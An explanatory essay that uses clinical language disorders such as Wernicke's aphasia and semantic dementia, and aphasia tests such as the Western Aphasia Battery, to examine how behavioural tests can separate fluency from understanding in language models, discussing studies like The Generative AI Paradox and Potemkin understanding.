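# What Language Disorders Reveal about Behavioral Tests of Machine Understanding

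## Why fluent language is weak evidence of understanding

Language disorders are impairments in producing or understanding language. Brain damage can leave one person able to speak easily but unable to follow a simple instruction, and another barely able to produce a word but still able to play chess. Clinicians have developed tests to distinguish such cases, because conversation shows only part of what someone can do. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to answer and act on requests. Researchers who evaluate these models have a related measurement problem, because the models tend to write well whether or not their answers are right.

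People normally take good speech as a sign of good thought. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, trace this habit to ordinary conversation, where what people say draws on what they know, infer and want. Someone who tells a 15-year-old that he can't go into a bar, for example, is applying a rule about age to what they know of his. The habit works well with people because these abilities usually develop together. Hardly anyone becomes fluent in English without also learning what most English words are about. Alan Turing relied on the same link in 1950, when he proposed judging a machine by whether its typed conversation could pass for a person's. Mahowald and colleagues think the link is misleading when applied to machines. They describe two fallacies. The first is that anything good at language must be good at thought, and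 the second is that anything bad at thought must be a bad model of language.

How much fluency proves depends on how often it turns up without understanding. In terms of probability, the weight of the evidence is the ratio

P(fluent | understands) / P(fluent | does not understand).

Healthy adults very rarely produce fluent language without understanding it, so we can reasonably infer understanding from their fluency. Fluency without understanding is more likely in people with certain kinds of brain damage, and much more likely still in systems trained on text, which makes fluency weaker evidence in both cases.

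### The disorders

Aphasia is an acquired language impairment caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. *Aphasia* (Huang, 2025), an entry in the MSD Manual for clinicians, places the language areas in the left hemisphere for right-handed people and about two-thirds of left-handed people. Fluency is the ability to produce well-formed, connected language at a normal rate, whatever its content. Comprehension is the ability to get the right meaning from language, and it shows in what a person then does or chooses. In a bedside examination, the clinician therefore listens to spontaneous speech but also asks the patient to name objects, repeat phrases, point to things, carry out commands and answer yes-or-no questions.

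Semantic memory is general knowledge of what things, people and words are, such as knowing that penguins are birds that swim, as opposed to memory of events. Semantic dementia is a degenerative disease that erodes this knowledge while speech stays fluent and grammatical. Cole, Clark and Poole (2024), in *Semantic dementia*, describe a 69-year-old woman who could repeat phrases and write full sentences about her holiday, but who could identify a penguin only as a "bird". The clinical review *Frontotemporal Dementias* adds that people with the disease also fail tasks that use pictures or sounds in place of words, which suggests that they lose concepts and not only vocabulary.

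| Condition | What fails | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Wernicke's aphasia | Comprehension of speech, and often of writing; choice of words | Fluent speech with normal rhythm |
| Broca's aphasia | Fluent speech and writing | Comprehension, relatively well |
| Global aphasia | Nearly all speech and comprehension | In some people, arithmetic, chess, and causal and social reasoning |
| Semantic dementia | Knowledge of words, objects and people | Fluent, grammatical speech; repetition |
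| Echolalia with poor comprehension | Getting meaning from the words repeated | Repetition of what someone has said |

Echolalia, repeating another person's words immediately or later, is a behaviour that occurs in several conditions, and some people who echo understand a good deal. The other rows of the table also simplify. Huang warns that the types of aphasia overlap and that listing a person's particular deficits is often more precise than naming a type.

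Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when one ability fails and another survives. A single dissociation may only mean that the failed task is harder. That explanation is much less likely when different people show opposite patterns, which is called a double dissociation. For example, people with semantic dementia can produce a grammatical sentence but fail a picture task about everyday objects, while some people with severe aphasia can do the picture task but can't produce a grammatical sentence.

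### What training rewards

Training a language model starts with a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then computes a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss slightly, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

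Nothing in that formula refers to truth. Learning agreement between subject and verb lowers the loss in text on any subject, while learning a fact about penguins helps only in text about penguins. In an example from Mahowald and colleagues, "are" is far more likely than "is" after "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet". Factual knowledge also lowers the loss, but less often. *Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) discusses the example "The capital city of the Netherlands is". To give "Amsterdam" a high probability there, a model needs something that functions as knowledge of the fact, although a plausible wrong city would make an equally good sentence.

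The order of learning fits this account. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, examined ten versions of the open model OLMo-2 7B, saved between 1 billion and about 4 trillion training tokens. Each version continued short openings such as "Once upon", and a second model scored its sentences for grammatical acceptability. The model began producing well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the way through that training. Its scores on school science questions, commonsense completions and mathematical word problems kept improving afterwards. The result comes from one fairly small model and doesn't show how far the later abilities can develop.

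Developers then train the model further, for instance on human ratings of its answers, and this later training can reward correct answers much more directly. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, credit this training with marked recent gains in reasoning. But it starts from a model that already writes well. Models with and without the relevant knowledge will both produce fluent answers, so both probabilities in the ratio above are close to 1, and a fluent answer hardly shifts the odds.

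### A working definition of a world model

It is more useful to look for a world model, meaning internal information about a situation and how it changes, which supports correct answers when someone alters the wording or the situation. Suppose that in a story, Ann puts her keys in a drawer and Ben moves them to a coat pocket. A system with a world model of the story can correctly answer questions about where the keys are, and where they would be if Ben put them back or the coat went to the cleaner's, even when the questions are phrased in ways it has not met before.

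Researchers differ on whether to define the term by behaviour or by what goes on inside the network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define it by the inside. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera α turns the state of the room, w, into an image, and the first part of the network, f₁, turns the image into internal activity. The network contains a world model if some simple function g can read the robot's place on a floor plan off that activity, so that

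g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

where φ is the function that takes the real room to the plan. The word "simple" matters, since a sufficiently complicated g could do all the modelling itself and the network would deserve no credit. Li and colleagues do not require the network to simulate the effects of actions. They also refuse to count perfect accuracy as proof, because a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table.

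The behavioural definition deals with the lookup table in another way, by changing a rule of the game so that the table has no entry. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that a language model that gave nearly perfect directions in Manhattan failed similarly when researchers blocked 1 percent of the streets. Behaviour can't completely rule out a table, since a big enough one would cover any fixed list of changes, but a table becomes a worse explanation each time the system handles a change that the table's maker could not have foreseen.

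Researchers disagree about whether text alone gives a model such information. According to Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever holds that text is a projection of the world and that a network learns a compressed representation of that world. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati attributes the models' success to approximate retrieval from memorised training text. The two views lead to different expectations of how models will perform on altered questions, which is a good reason to include alteration in the definition.

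This definition of understanding doesn't require consciousness. A robot vacuum cleaner can have a floor plan without anyone supposing that it feels something. The definition also leaves open whether a model's words refer to things in the way a person's do. Van Dijk and colleagues take a stronger position, that people attribute understanding to one another because doing so predicts behaviour, and that the same standard could apply to models, but the tests don't depend on accepting this.

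### Formal and functional competence

In the best-known attempt to divide up what language models can do, Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right. It lets an English speaker tell that *blick* could be a word and *bnick* could not, that "the dogs in the bedroom" takes "are" rather than "is", and that "a beautiful five days" is fine although "a days" is not. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world. It calls on abilities that are not specific to language, of which they discuss four: formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social reasoning. They base the division on evidence that language and reasoning rely on separate networks in the human brain.

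In one of their examples, a model may handle the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly but, when told that the syntax is better, fail to infer that the semantics is better too.

Formal competence includes more than fluency. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words and word combinations as formal, and general conceptual knowledge as functional. A person with Wernicke's aphasia, who speaks fluently but no longer understands what words mean, has therefore lost a good deal of formal competence. Semantic dementia also leaves speech fluent, but it damages conceptual knowledge itself, which is part of functional competence.

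Mahowald and colleagues judged that the models of the time had near-human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. Their evidence included GPT-3's trouble with three-digit addition and GPT-4's trouble with arithmetic on large numbers. This assessment is now historical, since it describes models from 2023 and earlier. They suspected that functional competence would need separate machinery, but they never claimed that it was out of reach for a system that learns from language. One of them, Tenenbaum (2026), still argues that language alone is not enough to build a thinking machine.

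Hanna and colleagues looked for the separate machinery in five models, using five formal and five functional tasks. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that still does the task after the researchers overwrite everything outside it with activity from a different input. Circuits for formal tasks shared little with circuits for functional ones, as the hypothesis predicts, but the formal circuits also shared little with one another. When the researchers tested how well one task's circuit could perform another task, the formal circuits did better on formal tasks and the functional circuits on functional ones, so the evidence for separate machinery is partial at most.

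Critics have attacked the distinction from opposite sides. Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, deny that models have formal competence. They showed that ChatGPT missed agreement errors it caught on other occasions, and justified a wrong judgment with an explanation no human speaker would give. But this evidence comes from a few exchanges with an early system, and asking a chatbot to judge a sentence is a different task from checking which of two sentences it assigns a higher probability, the method used to gather much of the favourable evidence. Their other objection, which has held up better, is that damage may separate two abilities in an adult even if those abilities did not develop separately and do not work separately in a healthy brain.

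Van Dijk and colleagues accept that the distinction is useful but doubt that anyone can measure it in a model. A clinician can give a person with aphasia a nonverbal task, such as composing music, but the reasoning tests given to language models arrive as text. A model may therefore fail because of how a question is worded, or succeed because of some regularity in the wording. They add that a failed test does not prove the ability is absent, and they recommend asking each question in several paraphrases and sampling several answers to each. This objection has the most practical consequences of all those raised, because it concerns the design of the test and applies to strong models as much as to weak ones.

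### The 2020 comparison with Wernicke's aphasia

In June 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander compared machine text to fluent aphasia on his blog, Slate Star Codex. A commenter had remarked how alien it felt to watch something use language perfectly without quite making sense. Alexander answered that people can do this too, and linked a video of a man with Wernicke's aphasia. He gave the textbook explanation, which he called an oversimplification, that Wernicke's area handles meaning and Broca's area handles structure and flow, so damage to Wernicke's area leaves fluent speech that means little.

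He then asked whether the comparison teaches anything about GPT-3 or neural networks, and wrote, "I lean towards no." He thought that GPT-3 already made more sense than a person with Wernicke's aphasia, and that whatever it was doing was on a higher level than the division between the two brain areas. He added that he did not know enough neuroscience to have an educated opinion on what caused that division.

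His conclusion looks right, and another reason for it is that similar output can have quite different causes. A person with Wernicke's aphasia had a working language system before the injury and, as the National Aphasia Association notes, may keep intellectual abilities unrelated to language completely intact. GPT-3 had no injury and no earlier healthy state to lose. One reader suggested in a comment on the post that the model simply learns grammar more easily than word meanings, an explanation based on training rather than brain areas.

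The clinical method for testing comprehension carries over to language models. When clinicians suspect that fluent speech hides poor comprehension, they stop relying on the speech and set a task whose result depends on meaning. The simplest of these tasks are now much less useful for testing language models, because current models pass most of them, and a pass may reflect either a world model or exposure to many similar items in training. It remains unclear which test designs can still separate fluency from understanding.

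## Wernicke's aphasia: fluent speech with poor comprehension

In 1874, the German physician Carl Wernicke described the aphasia now named after him. He reported on ten people, but the idea of a brain area for comprehension came from one of them, a 75-year-old woman who understood so little speech that some people thought she was deaf. According to O'Sullivan, Brownsett and Copland (2019), in *Language and language disorders*, her only localized brain damage was at the top of the left temporal lobe.

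People with Wernicke's aphasia speak with a normal rhythm but make errors in their words. Clinicians call a wrong word or a wrong sound a paraphasia, and the textbook *Clinical Methods* (1990) gives examples of both. Saying "fish" for "dish" is a phonemic paraphasia, which changes a speech sound. "I cleaned my fingernails with an ice pick" contains a semantic paraphasia, a real word with the wrong meaning. If listeners can't tell which word the speaker intended, the error is a neologism, an invented word. Speakers also use empty words such as "thing" and "place" instead of the specific words needed to make their point.

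Grammar is less impaired than vocabulary, but it is still affected. Van der Zande, van Cranenburgh and Tsiwah (2026), in *From thought to language*, compared transcripts from 34 people with Wernicke's aphasia with transcripts from healthy speakers. They found that the differences were partly syntactic, and they describe the syntax in Wernicke's aphasia as simplified.

Many people with Wernicke's aphasia don't notice how impaired their language is. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe patients who seem puzzled that the clinician can't follow them, and this lack of awareness can hinder therapy. Doctors sometimes mislabel the condition as confusion. In an older study that van der Zande and colleagues discuss, experts who read transcripts without any background information often mistook Wernicke's aphasia for schizophrenia. In a hospital, that mistake can delay treatment for a stroke.

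The comprehension deficit ranges from severe to fairly mild. *Audiovisual integration of speech in a patient with Broca's Aphasia* (Andersen and Starrfelt, 2015) describes MK, a Danish man tested at age 42, several years after his stroke. He could say "Actually I feel very good" and describe a picture in short, complete sentences, but he said "spoon" for "fork" and "brushtooth" for "toothbrush", although he could write "toothbrush" correctly. He worked part-time at a school. He answered most yes-or-no questions correctly but got "Is a dog larger than a horse?" wrong.

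### Why conversation hides the deficit

Conversation offers many cues to a suitable response besides the meaning of the words. O'Sullivan and colleagues note that people with this kind of damage can often tell from intonation that someone has asked a question, and they reply with the intonation of an answer. Routine also helps, since "very well, thank you" is a good reply to "How are you today?" whether or not the person understood a word. And when a nurse says "take this" while holding out a pill and a cup of water, the gesture shows what to do.

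Comprehension tests can also give weak evidence. Suppose that 98 percent of people who understand the nurse take the pill, and so do 80 percent of people who don't, because they can see the cup. Taking the pill then favours understanding by a ratio of only 98 to 80, or about 1.2. If the nurse puts the cup away and asks for something less obvious, people have only the words to guide them. If just 10 percent of those who don't understand now do as asked, the ratio rises to 9.8, even though the words are no harder.

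A bedside test can also make comprehension look worse than it is, because anything that interferes with the requested action can look like a failure to understand. O'Sullivan and colleagues give the example of "touch your left ear", which someone may get wrong because they confuse left and right. A person who has just lost the use of an arm may be too distressed to attend to the wording.

### Five scores from the Western Aphasia Battery

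Testing several abilities and comparing the results solves both problems. Harold Goodglass and Edith Kaplan published the Boston Diagnostic Aphasia Examination in 1972. It produces 38 scores or ratings, according to course notes from Le Moyne College. Andrew Kertesz based the 1979 Western Aphasia Battery on the Boston examination's format, according to the stroke rehabilitation site Strokengine. The Western battery summarizes its spoken-language part in five scores out of 10.

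In a teaching version, Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Sample of Western Aphasia Battery*, the examiner asks six simple questions, such as the patient's name and address, then asks the patient to describe a picture. The examiner rates the same speech for both information and fluency. The information score depends on how many answers were correct and how much of the picture the patient described. The fluency score depends on sentences, grammar, effort and pronunciation. A patient who produces a stream of invented words with normal rhythm and answers only one question correctly gets 7 for fluency and 2 for information.

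Comprehension has three parts: yes-or-no questions (60 points), pointing to things the examiner names (60) and following commands of increasing length (80). The examiner divides the total by 20. Repetition runs from words to sentences and has 100 points, which the examiner divides by 10. Naming, also out of 100, consists mostly of naming objects. The Aphasia Quotient is then

AQ = 2 × (fluency + information + comprehension + repetition + naming),

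with a maximum of 100. Kertesz and Poole, in *The Aphasia Quotient*, introduced the measure after examining 150 people with aphasia and 59 people without it. A quotient below 93.8 counts as aphasia. *Effects of Damage to the Integrity of the Left Dual-Stream Frontotemporal Network*, a study of stroke patients, uses the usual severity bands: very severe up to 25, severe from 26 to 50, moderate from 51 to 75, and mild from 76.

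A hypothetical patient scores 9 for fluency, 5 for information, 4 for comprehension, 4 for repetition and 2 for naming. The diagnosis is Wernicke's aphasia because the patient speaks fluently but has poor comprehension and repetition. The scores add up to 24, and doubling that gives a quotient of 48, which is severe. The people with Wernicke's aphasia studied by van der Zande and colleagues had a similar average quotient of 51.8, with a range from 28.2 to 74.4.

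The 9 is a little high. On the Hong Kong sheet, a 9 requires complete sentences that are mostly relevant, so a person speaking jargon would get a 7 and a quotient of 44. The fluency scale therefore measures relevance as well as form.

If only the repetition score changes, from 4 to 9, the quotient rises to 58, which is moderate, and the diagnosis becomes transcortical sensory aphasia, even though the person understands no more than before. BMJ Best Practice describes this disorder as fluent but meaningless speech with poor comprehension and well-preserved repetition.

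| Person | Fluency | Information | Comprehension | Repetition | Naming | AQ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented patient | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 48 | Wernicke's |
| Same patient, better repetition | 9 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 58 | Transcortical sensory |
| Second invented patient | 4 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 48 | Broca's |
| MK | 6 | 8 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 64 | Wernicke's |
| ML | 4 | 9 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 68 | Broca's |

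Andersen and Starrfelt tested ML, a Danish car mechanic with Broca's aphasia, with the same battery. (They report his quotient as 72, but his subscores give 68.) The second invented patient has the same quotient as the first but nearly the opposite problem, so a clinician can't tell from the quotient who needs help with understanding.

The quotient is also a poor guide to comprehension because comprehension supplies only 10 of the 50 points. *The Aphasia Recovery Cohort, an open-source chronic stroke repository* acknowledges that the weighting emphasises difficulties with speaking over difficulties with understanding. Someone with a perfect score on everything else and zero for comprehension would have a quotient of 80 and count as mildly impaired. The formula allows this profile, although no real person would have it, since answering the interview questions takes some comprehension.

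### Tasks that leave nothing else to go on

The most informative comprehension items are those that a person can't get right without relying on the words. The Western battery includes some commands of this kind. The examiner lays out a pen, a comb and a book, and says things like "Point with the pen to the book." MK got that one right but failed "Point to the book with the pen." Andersen and Starrfelt noticed that he always used the objects in the order he heard them. The Hong Kong sheet has four commands to point to one object with another, and a patient who picks up whichever object is named first will get two of them right, so the examiner would have learned very little from a single command.

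ML had trouble with the same part of the test but managed to follow the command "Put the pen on the book and then give it to me". Andersen and Starrfelt suggest that this command is closer to everyday speech. Knowing what people usually do with pens and books narrows what the examiner might want.

The Token Test, which Ennio De Renzi and Luigi Vignolo published in 1962, removes that kind of help. The examiner sets out 20 tokens, in two shapes, two sizes and five colours, and gives commands such as "Touch the small yellow circle." People have no habitual use for these tokens that could help them guess the command. A person who touches a token at random has a 1 in 20 chance of being right. If they understood only "yellow", four tokens still fit, and if they understood "yellow" and "circle", two do, so wrong choices show which words they understood. Later commands depend more on grammar. For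 example, the examiner asks the person to put one token on another, where either order would be equally sensible. Long commands also tax short-term memory, so a low score doesn't show whether comprehension or memory failed.

In word-picture matching, carefully chosen wrong answers make each error more informative. The examiner says "goat" and shows pictures of a goat and three foils: a coat, which sounds like the target; a sheep, which is related in meaning; and a spade, which is unrelated. Someone who keeps choosing the coat is probably having trouble telling speech sounds apart, while someone who keeps choosing the sheep has heard the word well enough and knows roughly what it means. If a person makes 30 errors by guessing, about 10 should fall on each kind of foil. If 26 of the 30 fall on the meaning foils, the person knows a good deal about those words, even though the score may be no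 better than chance. The same person might score nearly full marks if all the foils were unrelated to the target, such as a spade, a lamp and a shoe.

Yes-or-no questions have a different weakness, since some people tend to say yes to everything. Suppose a person says yes with probability *b*, whatever the question. On a list with equal numbers of true and false items, their expected accuracy is

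½*b* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½,

so the size of the habit has no effect on the score. The Hong Kong sheet has ten questions with the answer yes and ten with the answer no, and a person who always says yes gets 30 of the 60 points. To someone reading only the total, that could look like partial comprehension.

Pairing the questions deals with this. The examiner asks "Is a horse larger than a dog?" and later "Is a dog larger than a horse?", and gives credit only if both answers are right. A person with the habit then gets credit with probability *b*(1 − *b*), which is at most a quarter and falls to zero for someone who always says yes. Andersen and Starrfelt quote two questions that MK failed, "Is a dog larger than a horse?" and "Does July come before May?" They attribute the errors to the questions' grammar and the relations they involve. They may be right, but the correct answer to both questions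 is no, so a leaning towards yes would produce the same errors. Asking the reversed questions too would have distinguished between these explanations.

### How much the types mean

The labels in the last column of the table are less certain than the scores. Kertesz found in *Classification of Aphasic Phenomena* that most investigators recognised at least four types of aphasia (Broca's, Wernicke's, anomic and global), but fewer recognised the transcortical types. For investigators who don't recognise the transcortical types, the invented patient's better repetition would not change the diagnosis.

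The boundaries between aphasia types also cause problems. The case report *Dissociated repetition deficits in aphasia can reflect flexible interactions* describes a man with good comprehension and a repetition score of 8. He was classified as having anomic aphasia, a disorder of finding words, although he could name objects normally. A score of 6.9 or less would have made his diagnosis conduction aphasia, in which repetition is the main problem. The same report describes a woman whose scores fitted one type in the Western battery's scheme and another in a newer scheme with different boundaries.

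Fluency, which decides between Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia, is among the hardest scores to rate consistently. BMJ Best Practice warns that examiners often disagree about it because the term covers speed, grammar, effort and articulation, and a person can do well on one and badly on another. *Common predictors of spoken and written language performance in aphasia* added a "Borderline Fluent" group for people with ratings of 5 or 6 who were recovering from Broca's aphasia. MK's rating of 6 placed him with Wernicke's aphasia and ML's rating of 4 with Broca's, but their comprehension totals were close, at 134 and 144 out of 200. Although Broca's aphasia is known for good comprehension, ML scored lower than MK on the commands, the hardest part of the test (28 against 35 out of 80).

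The subtypes of aphasia are probably not natural kinds, meaning groups that exist however people are sorted. O'Sullivan and colleagues say that most patients don't fit neatly into any of them. They think certain symptoms occur together mainly because one branch of an artery feeds the side of the temporal lobe, and a clot there damages everything the branch feeds, whether or not those areas do related work. They also report that speech therapists make little use of the subtypes, which have no role in choosing a treatment. This criticism doesn't apply to the profile of scores, which is also the part researchers can copy when they test a language model.

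### Writing an answer and recognising one

The first well-known study to set production against comprehension in language models was West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*. Their hypothesis was that models learn to generate good answers without needing to understand them, whereas people can rarely produce expert work without understanding it. For a task *t*, with *g* for performance at generating and *u* for performance at understanding, they write it as

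g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε.

In words, a person who writes answers as well as the model should outperform it at understanding by more than some reasonable margin ε. The formula includes people because, when a model writes answers better than it chooses them, the writing task may simply have been easier. That explanation is weaker if people choose better than they write on the same material.

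They measured understanding in two ways. In the first, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote answers for items from 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading, summaries and common sense, and then tried to pick the right answer to the same items from a list. Crowd workers judged whether the written answers were correct and also took the multiple-choice version. At least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both models did on 7.

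The choice of foils also made a large difference here. In one summarising task, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the foils were about something else. Its accuracy fell to 19 percent when they were subtly wrong, while people stayed consistently accurate. Anyone using only the easy foils would have concluded that the model understood the articles perfectly.

In the second measure, a model wrote a passage and then answered multiple-choice questions about it. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. The models often got such questions wrong, more often than people who read the same passages.

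The evidence about humans is weaker than the formula suggests. In the first experiment, some people wrote the datasets' answers and others later chose among them, so the experiment didn't compare anyone's writing with their own comprehension. In the second, West and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people can answer simple questions about their own writing with high accuracy. That is plausible, but it is the contrast they wanted to establish. Their image experiments are even weaker evidence of a dissociation, because Midjourney made the pictures and other systems answered the questions about them.

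Later work doesn't treat the paradox as a general law. Many developers rely on the opposite pattern, in which a model checks answers better than it writes them. For instance, they have a model generate many solutions to a mathematics problem and keep the ones that pass a check. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes the paradox as the reverse of this usual pattern and suggests that the two may have different causes, since they appear in different kinds of task. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) takes the weakness at judging to be greatest in small models. West and colleagues had also expected smaller models to do worse. Their results are about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, but their experiment with easy and hard foils is still worth copying.

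### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) moved the contrast from whole answers to single concepts. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme and, when asked, answers that it doesn't.

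They begin with the question of why a short exam works for people. Let *X* be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that assigns 1 to the valid strings and 0 to the others, and *f*\* is the correct one. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one or two questions will reveal it. Call the set of interpretations that people actually hold *F*ₕ. A keystone set *S* is then a smallest set of questions such that

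if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who answers every keystone correctly must therefore understand the concept. A model's interpretation may lie outside *F*ₕ, in which case it can pass every keystone and still make errors elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call each such error a potemkin. The same reasoning applies to any human test given to a model, including clinical tests, because a test designed around the ways people fail may miss other kinds of failure.

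The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone in their experiment. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, the researchers then asked it to classify examples as fitting the concept or not, generate examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't qualify. The average potemkin rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing.

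The first of those figures, 0.55 for classification, is double the actual error rate of about 28 percent. A model that guesses will get half of the yes-or-no classifications right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 mean chance. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the doubling inflates the numbers, and gives a corrected table with everything halved. But the original table's caption mentions scaling only for classification, so 0.40 for generating and editing should mean that 40 percent of the answers were wrong. Correcting for chance is reasonable, but with doubled and undoubled figures side by side, a reader will easily mistake classification for the models' weakest skill, when they made fewer errors at it than at the other two.

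The post's complaint about the lack of a human comparison is more serious. Students can memorise a definition and then fail to apply it, so a correct definition is a weak keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues answer with examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make. They also tried requiring several correct classifications along with the definition, which improved performance on further questions only modestly. Neither step measures how often people who can define a sunk cost fail to spot one. Kertesz and Poole tested 59 people without aphasia before interpreting anyone's quotient, and a similar control group here would have cost little. The post's author guesses that people would not be wrong 20 to 30 percent of the time. That seems likely for slant rhymes but less likely for game theory.

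Some of the test material may also be flawed. For the psychological biases, the researchers collected 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired behavioural scientists to label them. If experts could reasonably disagree about a post, some of the answers counted as errors are reasonable disagreements with the label.

A second experiment does not rely on outside labels. The model produces an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then classifies it in a separate conversation. Mancoridis and colleagues call the mismatch rate incoherence, again doubling it so that 1 means chance. Incoherence was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Claude 3.5, which correspond to mismatch rates of about 32 and 31 percent. It was 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. High incoherence was therefore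 not a fixed property of language models, even in 2025.

In a third procedure, each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its own answers. The reasoning models had no such advantage here. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 0.50, while DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning training, had 0.38. The LessWrong author found this puzzling and could not explain it. It may be because the procedure counts a bad question, a slip in the answer and an overly strict grade as the same disagreement.

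The comparison with aphasia is limited, because a good definition is informative as well as fluent, and a person with severe Wernicke's aphasia usually couldn't give one. The models in this study would have scored high on the Western Aphasia Battery's scales for both fluency and information. They resemble the clinical case only in that one impressive performance led observers to expect another.

### The same design on newer models

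Mancoridis and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier. The closest thing to an update is *PotARCin*, in which Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) applied the same design to different material, the visual puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For 400 of these puzzles, they also asked five models to write a program that carries out the rule, judge five pairs as valid or invalid, make up a new pair, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to an input.

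On the ordinary task, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 84 and 89 percent of the puzzles. Across the five models, the share of puzzles on which a model passed all five of the other tests ranged from 21 to 58 percent. Part of that drop comes from requiring five passes at once, since a model that passes each of five unrelated tests 85 percent of the time passes all five only 44 percent of the time. When Beger and colleagues repeated this calculation with each model's real scores, they found that the models passed all five tests more often than it predicts, because they tended to pass or fail the same puzzles across tests.

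The drop still changed the ranking. Kimi K2.5 was the weakest of the five on the ordinary task, at 63.4 percent, but it passed all five tests on 38.6 percent of the puzzles, nearly twice the share for MiniMax M2.5, which had beaten it on the ordinary task. The order of difficulty also changed. Definition was the easy part in the 2025 study but was now among the hardest tests, presumably because writing a working program is much harder than writing a sentence that sounds right.

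The judging test shows the value of good foils and of checking for a response habit. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made, wrong answers made by people were the hardest to spot. GPT-5.4 accepted 47 percent of these and Claude 65 percent, although GPT-5.4 accepted none of the wrong answers that a program had made by changing a colour. Most of the pairs were invalid, so a model that always answered "invalid" would judge all five pairs correctly on 16 percent of the new puzzles. Gemini scored 19 percent and MiniMax 14, both close to that baseline, so their scores are weak evidence that they can tell right answers from wrong ones.

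Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program and then gave a wrong answer on another test, the answer agreed with the program only 21 percent of the time. A low figure is expected, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a right program. The 21 percent comes from programs that passed the original examples but differed from the true rule on some other grid. The finding does rule out the explanation that the model consistently applied a single mistaken rule. But each test took place in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again each time, and it didn't always arrive at the same one. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets.

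Beger and colleagues compared five different tests with one test repeated five times, using 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed in full. The five different tests turned up a failure in 25.5 percent of trials, and the repeated test did so in 20.2 percent. Beger and colleagues take this as an argument for using a variety of tests. But they report in a footnote that without the test in which the model makes up a new pair, the figures are 15.0 and 14.4 percent, so their evidence is a small effect in one model.

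All five tests were much harder on the 50 new puzzles, and no model passed all five on more than 8 percent of them. Some of the models had probably seen the public puzzles in training. The study again lacks a proper human comparison. The researchers only checked that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle in the ordinary way, so nobody knows how many people would pass all five tests.

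Repeating a test can also show how dependably a model has grasped a rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) used similar puzzles, each with ten new grids to solve by the same rule. The open model Qwen3.5-27B got at least one grid right on 93 percent of the puzzles and all ten on 23 percent. If its correct answers had been spread randomly across the puzzles, its overall accuracy of 63 percent would have produced ten out of ten on only about 1 percent. So it seems to have had a dependable grasp of some rules and a patchy grasp of many others. A test with one grid per puzzle would have given a correct answer the same credit in either case.

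## Echolalia: repeating speech without understanding it

Many people with aphasia have trouble repeating a sentence, but in the transcortical aphasias, repetition survives much better than other language abilities. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe transcortical motor aphasia as making a person's own speech halting and ungrammatical, and transcortical sensory aphasia as impairing comprehension. In mixed transcortical aphasia, spontaneous speech and comprehension both fail, and repetition may be nearly the only language ability left.

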